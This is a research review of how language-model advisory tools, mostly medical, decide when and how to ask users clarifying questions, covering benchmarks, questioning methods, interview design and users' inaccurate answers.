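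These models date from early 2025, and none of the tasks involved advice. Huang and colleagues' arithmetic problems give some evidence that the loss is not inevitable in later models, at least in simple arithmetic. In the harder set, GPT-5-mini answered every problem correctly even when it had to collect four facts one turn at a time, and Gemini 3 Flash was right 98.4% of the time. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 48.5% with one missing fact to 19.5% with four, mostly because it stopped asking and guessed.

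It isn't a reason to avoid asking questions, either. Laban and Hayashi compared facts that arrive gradually with the same facts given all at once, but a user who doesn't know which facts matter can't supply them all at once. Without an interview, the model would realistically have to answer from the opening message. In Breda and colleagues' study with Fitbit users, chatbots that interviewed people were more accurate than one that let the user lead. In the logic and gene problems, spreading a fixed number of questions over more turns often gathered more of the necessary facts than asking them together, presumably because the model could use each reply to choose its next question.

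### Possible causes

The most common explanation for premature answers is how models are trained. Developers have people rate a model's replies, then train the model to produce replies like those rated highly. Su and Cardie argue that raters reward replies that look immediately helpful, so a model learns to answer even when it could have recognized that the question was ambiguous. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which this kind of training tended to make models overconfident.

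The evidence for this explanation is indirect. It could explain why models label questions ambiguous more often than they ask about them, but a simpler explanation is that Su and Cardie's instructions called for an answer. That makes it harder to explain why models almost never answered "not sure" in the planning problems, where the instructions offered it as an option. Neither study tested the explanation directly by training a model with different rewards to see whether it asked more.

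Lack of knowledge about the subject explains some failures. When Huang and colleagues gave models the text of 59 diagnostic guidelines, including the one each case came from, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on cases with three missing facts rose from 55.7% to 88.4%. The accuracy of a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters rose from 32.2% to 78.4%. These gains are probably larger than they would be in a real tool, because the researchers had built the cases from the same text. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain every failure, because models also missed facts in the logic puzzles, which state every rule the model needs.

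Some models stopped asking questions too early, when they could have found the missing facts. Huang and colleagues tested this with puzzles that had three missing facts, rejecting any answer given before the model had asked three questions. The model still chose its own questions and could stop after three, even if none had been useful. The share of conversations that ended with enough information rose from 27.5% to 53.2% for Qwen3-30B and from 56.0% to 65.7% for the smaller Qwen model. The share barely changed for GPT-5-mini, which seldom stopped that early.

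The two reasoning models in Laban and Hayashi's tests, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reasoned longer before each reply, but their performance dropped about as much as the other models' when facts arrived gradually. Their replies were about a third longer on average, and the researchers found that longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. The link between length and assumptions is only a correlation, and both models are now old.

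Researchers have paid less attention to why models ask too much. One likely cause is that a model can't reliably tell when it has enough information, which would lead it to ask too little in some cases and too much in others. Another likely cause is the instructions it receives. When Huang and colleagues rejected Qwen3-30B's early answers, the model went from 3.7 turns per puzzle to 4.9, a larger increase than the three-question minimum required. The researchers suggest that a rejection signals that information is missing and makes the model more cautious for the rest of the conversation. An instruction such as "always ask before answering" could have a similar effect on an advisory tool, even when a user's first message already contains every decisive fact.

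## Methods for making a model ask better questions

The easiest way to get a model to ask more questions is to tell it that it may ask them. Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) tried this in *MediQ*, using the medical cases that Huang and colleagues later reused. A model playing the doctor received the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and a multiple-choice question such as which treatment was best. At each turn it could either question a simulated patient or choose an answer.

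On the main set of cases, three of the four models did worse when they had the option to ask questions than when they had to answer immediately. GPT-3.5 fell from 45.6% to 42.2% and the larger Llama 3 model from 58.5% to 55.1%, while GPT-4 improved. In most conversations the models asked no questions. When they did ask, they often repeated a question or asked about something the patient's record didn't cover.

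The replies were still useful. When the researchers deleted the repeated questions and rewrote the conversation as a paragraph about the patient, GPT-3.5 scored about 47.9%, higher than it did without asking any questions. So part of the problem was that the model performed less well with a transcript than with a case description.

Newer models also respond unpredictably to an instruction to ask, so a developer can't assume that what works with one will work with another. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, gave four small open-weight models mathematics, coding and writing tasks in which the user revealed one fact per turn. Telling the models to ask when unsure raised the share of tasks that IBM's Granite 4.1 completed correctly from 59.8% to 81.1%. The same instruction lowered the scores of Google's Gemma 4 and Mistral's Ministral 3 by almost five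 percentage points each and made no real difference to Qwen 3.5.

### Judging confidence as a separate step

Li, Balachandran and colleagues had the model decide whether it knew enough before it wrote a question or an answer. The model first writes an assessment of the patient that notes what is missing. It then rates its confidence three times on a five-point scale, giving its reasons each time, and the program averages the ratings. If the average is below a threshold, the model asks one question, adds the reply to its notes and rates its confidence again. Otherwise it answers.

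| What GPT-3.5 had to work with | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Opening information, no questions | 45.6% |
| Opening information, with permission to ask | 42.2% |
| The same, with a separate confidence step | 50.2% |
| The complete case | 55.8% |

The separate step recovered a little under half of the accuracy that GPT-3.5 lost when the case was incomplete. The written reasons mattered more than repeating the rating, since averaging three ratings without reasons lowered accuracy. The reasons had little effect on when the model asked questions, but they improved the questions. In one case, the model noted that the patient had listed current medicines but had not mentioned liver disease or allergies, then asked about yellowing skin, abdominal pain and dark urine.

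*KnowGuard* (2025) criticizes methods of this kind for measuring the model's confidence instead of identifying missing evidence. It proposes searching a medical knowledge graph, a database of links between medical concepts, for missing evidence before the model decides whether to answer. A confidence rating, like any confidence threshold, also doesn't account for how harmful a wrong answer would be.

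Developers can also have a program design the rule for when a model should ask and when it should answer. In *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines*, Sviridov, Oskin and colleagues (2026) had one language model repeatedly rewrite the rule and kept the versions that scored well on MediQ's training cases. With Qwen 3.5, the best evolved rule raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.6% and more than halved the amount of text the model produced. With Gemma 4, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 75.6%, but the model produced 92.6% less text, about 100 tokens (short pieces of words) per case. Gemma can't have asked many questions in so little text, so most of what it wrote under the older rule had added almost nothing to its score. The multiple-choice options probably helped it guess.

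### Comparing possible questions before asking one

A confidence step settles whether to ask but leaves the choice of question to the model. Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, add a calculation that compares several candidates. Their system repeats four steps:

1. The model lists five possible diagnoses and gives each a confidence score.
2. It writes several questions. Most of them test the leading diagnosis against one of the others, and one looks for a condition that isn't on the list.
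3. For each question, it imagines the patient answering yes and then no, and draws up a new list of diagnoses for each reply. The system scores the question from these two lists and asks the one with the highest score.
4. After the real reply, the system updates the confidence scores using Bayes' rule, which combines the earlier scores with the new evidence.

Questioning ends after ten questions, or sooner if the leading diagnosis passes 97% or is more than 85 percentage points ahead of the second.

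The largest part of the score is expected information gain:

IG = *H*(now) − [½ *H*(after yes) + ½ *H*(after no)]

Here *H* is the uncertainty in the list of diagnoses. Suppose a tool considers a pulled muscle and a kidney infection equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty, and can ask about fever. In this invented example, a yes would make the infection 90% likely and a no would make a pulled muscle 90% likely. Either answer would leave 0.47 bits, so asking would reduce the uncertainty by 0.53 bits. A question that left the two diagnoses equally likely would not reduce it at all.

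Information gain has a weight of 0.5 in the total. A second term, with a weight of 0.35, favours questions whose two replies point to different branches of medicine, so separating a lung condition from a heart condition counts for more than separating two kinds of pneumonia. A third term, with a weight of 0.15, favours questions that keep a broad range of diagnoses open, which discourages the system from settling on one too early.

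The formula gives yes and no equal weight, however likely each reply is. Almost everyone with back pain would say no if asked about numbness around the genitals, so the formula greatly overstates how much that question is likely to reveal. The error is useful here because it moves a question about a rare but dangerous condition up the list. But it moves questions about rare, harmless conditions up just as far, because the score, unlike a value-of-information calculation, doesn't account for harm.

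Wong and colleagues tested the system on 469 written cases from three collections, using Llama 3.3. They hid everything except the patient's basic details and main symptom. The table shows how often the top diagnosis was correct. "Plain questioning" means the model wrote its own question each turn, without scoring.

| Method | NEJM Image Challenge | MediQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 8.7% | 26.0% | 15.2% |
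| Plain questioning | 28.0% | 41.2% | 44.3% |
| MedClarify | 36.1% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Answering from the complete case | 36.8% | 50.4% | 49.9% |

MedClarify made 32.3% fewer diagnostic errors than answering immediately did. (The paper's introduction gives a reduction of about 48%, which doesn't match its accuracy figures.) It made 9.1% fewer errors than plain questioning. Accuracy was on average 26.9 percentage points higher than with immediate answers, and about 21 of those points came from asking questions at all. The scoring shortened interviews only slightly, from 9.8 questions per case to 9.0.

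Two features of the set-up may explain why plain questioning did far better here than in the MediQ experiment. Wong and colleagues' plain system had to write a question each turn, whereas the MediQ models could decline to ask and usually did. Another part of the program turned each reply into a sentence and added it to the case description, which is close to the rewriting that had helped GPT-3.5. Both features are easy to copy, and a developer could try them before building a scoring system.

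On the MediQ cases, scoring improved stronger models' results over plain questioning by varying amounts, with a gain of 7.8 points for DeepSeek-R1 but only 2.3 for GPT-5.1.

One of the published conversations shows how the scoring can improve a diagnosis. A 50-year-old man had felt severe pain in his lower chest for an hour. The plain system asked ten questions, nearly all about the heart, lungs and circulation, and diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had drunk alcohol, and correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis. But a man with that pain needs emergency care whichever diagnosis is right, and ten questions would delay it. Neither system could tell him to go to hospital, because the test accepted only diagnoses as answers.

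### Rewarding questions during training

The methods so far leave the model unchanged, but developers can also train a model to ask better questions by rewarding each question for the quality of the answer that follows it. The model writes several questions about the same incomplete request, and a simulated user who has the missing facts replies to each. The model gives advice after each reply, and a scorer compares that advice with the best advice for someone in the user's full situation. The developers then train the model on the questions that led to the highest-scoring advice. For the person with the sore back, they would reward a question about blood thinners if the reply changed the recommended painkiller, but not a question about the user's pharmacy.

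*STaR-GATE*, a 2024 paper by Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, teaches models to ask clarifying questions about people's preferences in everyday tasks. Li, Balachandran and colleagues noted the same year that this kind of work had made little progress in medicine. Also in 2024, Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi trained models using expected information gain as the reward, which is easier to calculate but can favour questions that don't improve the advice.

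When training rewards the final answer, a useless question can be rewarded because the model then guessed correctly. Huang and colleagues' measure of sufficiency would avoid this where a developer can work out which facts determine the answer. If a danger sign is rare, such as numbness in one simulated user in a thousand, asking about it will almost never change the advice, so training will discourage the question unless the developer includes many more such cases or penalises a missed one very heavily. The reward also needs a penalty for each question, or the model has no reason to stop asking.

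### Reading the model's internal signals

A model's hidden states may also indicate that information is missing, even when its reply doesn't. These are long lists of numbers that the model produces as it reads a message. Researchers can train a simple classifier, known as a probe, to tell from these numbers whether the message contains enough information to answer. Kamiński and colleagues had the model ask about the most important missing fact, instead of answering, whenever such a probe put the chance of missing information above 50%. This method doesn't require retraining the model, but it does require access to the hidden states, which companies that sell closed models don't normally give their customers.

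The researchers tested the gate on 423 conversations with a simulated user who held the missing facts. For comparison, they ran a perfect gate, which used the true labels to ask exactly when something was missing. They also tried Laban and Hayashi's final recap of everything the user had said.

| Tasks completed correctly | Qwen 3.5 | Granite 4.1 | Gemma 4 | Ministral 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
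| Gate using the probe | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Perfect gate | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Recap before the final answer | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |

The gate was fairly good at choosing when to ask. Between 74% and 88% of its interventions came when a fact was missing, compared with 54% to 58% for a gate that asked at random. It also reduced premature answers, from 94% to 23% with Gemma. Yet results clearly improved for only two of the four models and got worse for Qwen.

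The perfect gate did at most eight percentage points better than the probe, and with Qwen it did worse than no gate. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining gap comes from how models use a clarification once they have it. Premature answers also did little damage in this test because the models usually corrected themselves as more facts arrived, but a user given premature advice about a painkiller might act on it before the correction.

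The success of the recap may be the most practical result for an advisory tool. A recap is hard to time in an ordinary chat, but a tool that conducts an interview decides when to stop asking questions, so it can restate the facts at that point and answer from the restatement.

A probe trained on single questions failed in conversations, where it usually classified the information as complete one or two turns too early. The researchers had to train new probes on conversations, and a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages did about as well as those probes. A developer may therefore be able to detect missing information about as reliably without access to the model's hidden states.

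### Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) first described MAI-DxO, the most elaborate of these systems. A single language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another chooses tests that would distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that contradicts it. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency. After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

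Microsoft tests the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. A second language model, the "Gatekeeper", holds the rest of the file and releases a finding only when the panel asks for it. In October 2026 the company published new results in *Science*. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right on 83% of these cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right on 80% and the physicians on 47%.

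In one case, a patient had suffered months of falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) that GPT-5 on its own investigated nerve disorders and never found the cause. The panel linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

Good questioning explains only part of the 83%. The panel could also order blood tests, scans and biopsies, which a chatbot talking to someone at home cannot do. Much of the score also comes from the underlying model. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model was right on 78.6% of cases by itself and 81.9% as a panel, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With o3, the panel's clear advantage was lower test costs, which fell from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the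 panel. According to the Ukrainian report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), much of the improvement in the *Science* data also came from stronger base models.

The doctors in the comparison were generalists working alone, whereas specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard. Because every patient in the 304 cases was ill, the test couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

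The scoring also made questions almost free. In the 2025 version, a visit cost $300 however many questions the panel asked, which favoured asking before ordering a test. This worked well for a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had secretly drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, o3 treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel began by asking whether the patient had swallowed any hand sanitiser, the patient admitted it, and the panel reached the correct diagnosis at a cost of $795.

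### Why a written case is easier to question

The patient with the hand sanitiser confessed at once because the answer was in the file. Someone who has hidden a drinking problem from hospital staff may well deny it the first time a computer asks, so a tool that asks the right question still has to decide whether to believe the reply.

Simulated patients' replies are also easier to interpret than real ones. Nori and colleagues' Gatekeeper answered in clinical language, much as a doctor would write in a medical record. If a tool asked about numbness around the genitals, a reply based on a written case would give a clear finding. A worried person might reply "my leg's gone a bit funny, is that bad?", which is neither a yes nor a no. The tool would have to work out where the numbness was, ask again in simpler words and respond to the worry, without letting the person's own question end the interview.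 Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated patients gave clear yes-or-no replies, whereas real patients can be unsure or contradict themselves, and that this may have made their results look better.

A case writer who knew the diagnosis has also done part of the intake by choosing which details to record, so most of what a model can find in the file is useful. When a doctor or model asked for something the journal had not printed, the Gatekeeper made up a result that fitted the rest of the case, whereas a person at home can only say that they don't know.

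This matters most for test results. In one experiment, Wong and colleagues withheld only the scans and other images in the journal cases, and MedClarify's questions improved accuracy by 23.7 percentage points over answering immediately. The simulated patient could describe what the scans had shown. Most people who ask a chatbot about a new pain haven't had a scan, so the chatbot can't get that information by asking them.

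## Conducting the interview: number, order and form of questions

Unlike simulated patients, real people skip questions, misread them or give up, and drop-out varies widely between services. On Suicide.ca, a crisis service in Quebec, 6,300 people answered the first triage question over about nine months, but only 2,711 (43%) finished, according to *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform*. In *Real-World Evidence Shows Gaps in Awareness, Medical Help-Seeking, and Diagnosis*, a study of period pain and premenstrual symptoms, 96.9% of those who answered the first question completed the questionnaire. People in crisis probably have less patience for a form than people curious about their symptoms, so designers can't assume that one service's drop-out rate will apply to another.

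### How many questions people will answer

To test the effect of questionnaire length, Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025), in *Surely Shorter is Better?*, invited 4,000 Austrian households to complete a questionnaire described as taking either 35 or 50 minutes. The response rate was 38% for the shorter version and 34% for the longer one. Among people who started online, about the same share gave up on the short version (13%) as on the long one (12%), and the longer version didn't lead people to skip more of the questions that appeared in both.

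A survey's announced length may affect participation more than its actual length. In an earlier experiment that Hanson and colleagues review, 75% of people started a web survey when told it would take 10 minutes, compared with 62% when told 30. Sandelin (2022) cites several studies in which length made no difference to participation when people weren't told it in advance. Long surveys can still make people answer less carefully. Answers to later questions tend to be faster, shorter and more uniform, and Revilla and Hoehne (2020) cite research in which longer online surveys produced more "don't know" replies.

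These surveys are far longer than most chatbot interviews, and the Austrian respondents were paid to take part. The results suggest that two extra questions won't make many users quit, but that tools should ask for the most important facts early.

Needless questions seem to be more tiring than long ones. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) had two annotators compare 60 pairs of conversations in which a chatbot had asked the same number of questions. A language model had separately scored how worthwhile each question was, giving a low score if the user had already answered it, the chatbot could look up the answer, or the task didn't need it. The annotators found the conversation with the less worthwhile questions more tiring in 73.6% of their judgments, excluding ties. The number of words in the questions predicted their choice only 56.7% of the time, little better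 than chance. When the chatbot checked each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier replies, the burden on the user fell by a further 13%.

Zhang and colleagues also limited eight models to one, two or three questions in customer-service tasks with simulated users. The models kept 86% to 94% of the score they earned with unlimited questions, but they could do much of the work without asking anything. They kept 49% of the improvement that came from asking when limited to one question, and 80% when limited to three. In the shopping tasks, even models with no limit discovered only 31% of what the shopper wanted but hadn't said, so missed questions were a bigger problem there than extra ones.

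### Danger signs first

Questions about danger signs belong at the start, but the opening questions also affect how many people finish. *The effect of question order on outcomes* (Bendtsen, Garnett and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that put four groups of questions in random order for 7,334 people who had searched online for help with their drinking. On average, 52% of people abandoned the questionnaire, but fewer did so when it opened with how much they drank than when it opened with their quality of life or the harm alcohol had done them. The researchers suggest that people expected questions about consumption, and that the other questions took more effort or made them feel judged.

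Question order also changed the answers. People who first described their average drinking reported 9% less alcohol for the past week than people who answered in the opposite order. Those who first answered questions about harms from drinking reported heavier average drinking. A tool that changes the question order between users may therefore get different answers from people in the same situation.

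Someone who asked about a painkiller does not expect a question about numbness around the genitals. The tool can explain it in a sentence: "Back pain occasionally comes from trapped nerves that need urgent treatment. Since it began, have you noticed numbness between your legs or new trouble urinating?" Zhang and colleagues rate how easy a question is to read partly by whether it makes clear what the tool needs and why. None of these experiments tested the effect of giving a reason separately, so the case for doing so rests mostly on common sense.

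### One at a time or in a batch

The example above can ask about two symptoms at once because a yes to either leads to the same advice. When the replies would lead to different advice, asking several questions together saves turns but makes it easy for an answer to go missing.

In a conversation that Schaekermann and Sayres published from their research on Google's Wayfinding AI, a man asked about the normal range for platelets, the blood cells that help with clotting. The chatbot first replied with three questions, the last about medical conditions and medicines. He answered only the first, about his test result. The chatbot didn't ask about medicines in its next two replies. When it asked again, he mentioned that he took hydroxyurea, a drug that lowers the platelet count, and the chatbot called this "a very important piece of information".

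*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) tests a prompt that tells the model to ask one concrete question, wait for the reply and then answer, without first listing every possible meaning. When advice depends on several facts, the tool would need to repeat the question and reply. If it instead asks several questions at once, it should track which ones the user hasn't answered.

### The Wayfinding study

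The platelet conversation comes from one of four studies in which a total of 163 people in the United States asked prototype chatbots about their own health. Schaekermann and Sayres revised the design after each of the first three studies.

| Study | People | What they compared | What they preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | An immediate answer followed by questions, or only questions for at least four turns | 8 preferred to wait for the answer |
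| 2 | 11 | A chatbot trained to ask questions, or the ordinary model | 6 preferred the trained chatbot, 3 the ordinary one |
| 3 | 12 | Questions below the answer, or in a separate column | 6 preferred two columns, 4 preferred one |
| 4 | 130 | The finished Wayfinding AI, or the ordinary model | The Wayfinding AI on four of eight comparisons |

In the first study, all ten participants answered questions from the chatbot that held back its answer. In the second, only one in ten directly answered a question from the trained chatbot. Its replies were long, and the questions didn't always appear in the same place. Some participants missed them, and others took them as rhetorical. One described them as "just questions for me to ask myself and to think about". The researchers therefore moved the questions into a separate column next to the answer. In the third study, everyone who tried this layout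 wanted to see the answer from the start, without clicking to open it.

The fourth study was a blinded, randomised comparison. The 130 participants each discussed a health question of their own with both chatbots, in random order, for at least three minutes per chatbot. The ordinary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with no special instructions, asked a question in about 10% of its first replies. The Wayfinding AI asked one in about 96%, and 88% of its first replies contained a specific question, such as whether the user had recently had an infection.

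When participants rated each chatbot separately, they were more satisfied with the Wayfinding AI's helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, how well it tailored its replies, how well it understood their goals and how efficiently it got them an answer. When they compared the two directly, they still preferred it on all of these except efficiency, where they had no clear preference. They also had no clear preference on ease of use, help in achieving their goal, or which chatbot they would choose next time.

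Conversations about the cause of symptoms averaged 4.96 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 3.29 with the ordinary model. On other topics, such as diets or vaccines, the difference in length could have been due to chance. Some participants in the second study also saw less need for questions when they weren't trying to explain a symptom.

The study measured participants' preferences, but not whether they reached the right decision about their health. The finished chatbot also differed from the ordinary one in its questions and its layout, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Evidence that questions improve accuracy comes from other work, such as Breda and colleagues' study with Fitbit users.

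### Satisfied users check less

Higher satisfaction can even accompany worse decisions. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half answered two questions about their preferences before seeing the chatbot's recommendation, and the other half saw it immediately. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a requirement displayed on the same screen.

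| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the chatbot understood them better. They were also more likely to miss mistakes on the topics it had asked about. In the smart lock task, for example, the chatbot might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one they could install but that would take two weeks to arrive when they needed it within one. Participants accepted 60% of answers with this kind of mistake, compared with 43% when the mistake concerned something the chatbot hadn't asked about.

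The recommendations that followed questions also fitted people's preferences better, so Zheng and colleagues can't tell how much of the effect came from being asked and how much from the tailoring. The decisions were hypothetical, too. Still, the result weakens the case for judging an intake by how well users like it. It is also a reason to list the facts behind a tool's advice next to the advice, though this experiment didn't test whether such a list would make people check more carefully.

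### Open questions, closed questions and leading ones

Open questions let people report things the designer didn't expect, while closed questions limit answers to yes, no or a list of choices. Medical students interviewed for *Educational Impact of Generalist–Specialist Collaborative Outpatient Training for Medical Students* learned to start with open questions and fill in the gaps with closed ones. They noted that open questions don't draw out symptoms that patients haven't noticed or think are unrelated. In a chat, the user's first message often provides the information an open question would, so the tool can move quickly to specific questions.

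Doctors already rely mostly on closed questions. In 212 consultations, general practitioners asked patients 1,548 closed questions about their symptoms and 436 open ones, according to *Modes of Interaction in Naturally Occurring Medical Encounters With General Practitioners*. Specific questions can also help patients raise awkward concerns. In *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form*, a patient with lupus suspected that the pain in her side came from her liver but hesitated to say so because she didn't want to seem to be telling the doctor what to think. Patients like her found it easier to raise such worries because the pre-consultation form asked about them.

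For simple facts such as age or filing status, a few buttons may work better than a conversation. Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues (2025), in *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours*, had 50 people play clients describing a project to a design company. Those who picked from choices gave clearer information than those who wrote free text, though they rated the tool as less dependable. Adding a conversational AI also made the information clearer, but people found the tool less efficient. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), people rated AI interviews about as highly as a standard survey, or higher, yet many of those interviewed by text chat wanted the standard survey next time.

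The wording of a closed question can push people towards an answer. McCabe, Bergen and colleagues (2023), in *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments*, analysed recordings of 46 assessments at an English emergency department. The patients had come in because of self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Questions containing "any", "ever" or "at all", such as "Any suicidal thoughts?", invite a no, while "Are you feeling suicidal?" invites a yes. Patients disclosed self-harm in 2 of 26 replies to questions that invited a no and in 12 of 20 replies to questions that invited a yes. (The paper gives the second rate as 65%, though these counts make it 60%.)

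The numbers are small, and clinicians may have chosen the reassuring wording for patients who seemed better, although an earlier study by the same group found no such pattern. The wording matters most for danger signs, because when doctors ask about serious symptoms the patient hasn't mentioned, they tend to phrase the question as if they expect a no. Stivers and Tate (2022) give the example "You're not coughing up blood, right?" in *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*. Designers should check for such wording in both fixed questions and samples of a language model's questions.

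### Plain words and "I don't know"

*Health Literacy and Clear Communication Best Practices for Telemedicine* advises clinicians to use everyday words and to define any medical term they can't avoid. Someone who takes warfarin every day could answer no to "Do you take an anticoagulant?" Asking "Do you take a blood thinner, such as warfarin or apixaban?" instead gives them a name to recognise.

Some users won't know the answer even when the question is clear. When one of Google's prototypes asked a participant with watery eyes whether they blinked less while watching television, the participant replied, "I guess I hadn't noticed, sorry!" If a tool gives people no way to say they don't know, they have to guess, skip the question or leave. The tool should always record "I don't know" as missing information, not as a no.

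A user who first says "I don't know" may still be able to answer. The automated telephone interviewer described in *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025) gently asked people to try once more. An advisory tool can often ask for something easier, such as the name on the medicine box instead of the type of drug. If the fact remains unknown, the tool should give advice that is safe whatever the answer is or refer the user to someone who can find out.

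### Answering before the interview is over

A tool can give some advice before it has every fact. Suppose the person with the sore back has no danger signs but hasn't yet told the tool what medicines they take, or whether they have had ulcers or are pregnant. The tool could reply in any of these ways.

| Form of answer | Reply to "can I take ibuprofen for my back?" | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional | "Start with paracetamol. Ibuprofen may also suit you, but first, which medicines do you take, including ones from a supermarket?" | The user could come to harm by acting on the first version |
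| Conditional | "Avoid ibuprofen if you take a blood thinner, aspirin or naproxen, or if you're pregnant. If you've ever had a stomach ulcer, ask a pharmacist first. Otherwise, you can probably take it." | The user can't tell which condition applies |
| Stated assumption | "I'm assuming you take no other medicines, have never had an ulcer and aren't pregnant. If so, you can probably take it. Tell me if any of that is wrong." | A wrong assumption could cause serious harm |

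A provisional answer improves with each reply. The Wayfinding AI, described by Schaekermann and Sayres, also explains how the user's latest reply has changed the answer. The first version should give advice that would be acceptable whatever the missing facts are (here, paracetamol). Some users will act on that version without replying again, and an early answer can also mislead the model, as it did in Laban and Hayashi's tests.

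Sometimes the only safe provisional advice is to seek emergency care. Someone with a severe headache might need rest or an ambulance, depending on whether it came on suddenly. The tool should ask how quickly the headache came on before suggesting rest, and send the person for emergency care if they can't say.

A conditional answer works well when it depends on only a few facts that people know about themselves. It should list the exceptions before giving permission, since a reader who sees "yes" first may stop reading. It should also include advice for people who can't tell which condition applies, like the advice for patients without a testing kit in the ketoacidosis case used by Fraile Navarro and colleagues.

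A stated assumption is the quickest form to read, but it protects users only if they notice the mistake and correct it. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, even participants who were not asked questions first accepted 39% of the faulty answers, although they could see the requirement that each answer broke. An assumption is reasonable when the user knows the fact and has time to correct it. The waiter who asks about tax on her tips can read "assuming you and your husband file jointly" and object at any point before she files. An assumption is a poor way to find out whether someone takes blood thinners or aspirin, because a person who doesn't count their morning aspirin as a medicine would read "you take no other medicines" and agree.

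## How users' mistakes become wrong advice

Someone who says they take no medicines because they don't count a morning aspirin is trying to answer truthfully. Other users misremember a fact, misread it or hide it. In every case, the tool receives a clear but false statement. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) attributes incomplete and inaccurate medical histories to causes such as forgetfulness, low health literacy, fragmented care and non-disclosure. Across medicine, law, finance and tax, users' errors have five main origins.

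| Origin | Example |
|---|---|
| Misremembered fact | A waiter reports $12,000 in tips but received $18,000 |
| Misread device or form | Someone reports a resting heart rate of 20 because a smart ring showed it overnight |
| Misunderstood question | Someone who takes aspirin every morning says no when asked about medicines |
| False premise | Someone with a small lump in the armpit asks for the best treatment for lymphoma |
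| Deliberate concealment | A heavy drinker says they rarely drink |

A *false premise* is an untrue assumption built into the user's question, sometimes in a single word. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who asks about "period bleeding". A chatbot may assume that she still has periods and never ask whether she has been through the menopause, after which bleeding has different possible causes.

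### How common the errors are

Most of the measured rates come from medicine, and many concern what people tell doctors. On memory, *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study that compared older adults' reported medical histories with brain scans. Only 17.4% of those whose scans showed a stroke had reported one. Some of the others may never have known about it, and questions can't draw out a fact the user never knew. *VeriSim* also cites a national survey in which 36% of American adults had limited health literacy. That figure suggests how many people might misunderstand a medical question, but not how often they do.

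*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) found false premises in about 13% of 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The researchers warn that the share may be higher in medicine and law, where most users know less about the subject.

Concealment is common too. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, surveyed 4,510 American adults online. Most had withheld at least one of seven types of relevant information from a clinician, most often that they disagreed with a recommendation or hadn't understood an instruction. The most common reasons included not wanting to be judged and not wanting to hear how harmful their behaviour was. Withholding information differs from giving a false answer, but a direct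 question can force someone who would have stayed silent to either tell the truth or lie.

### Whether people tell a computer more

People may feel less embarrassed with a chatbot because there is no person to disapprove. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) cites a poll in which 36% of people who used AI for health advice said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which people who thought they were dealing with a computer were less afraid to disclose things and worried less about the impression they made.

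Their own experiment found no such benefit. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" The conversation was the same for everyone, but some imagined a doctor in the room, some a doctor typing to them and some a chatbot. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with the doctor in the room, 4.23 with the doctor typing and 3.85 with the chatbot. The difference between the typing doctor and the chatbot could be due to chance, so people's lower willingness to disclose to the chatbot may be due as much to the screen as to the machine.

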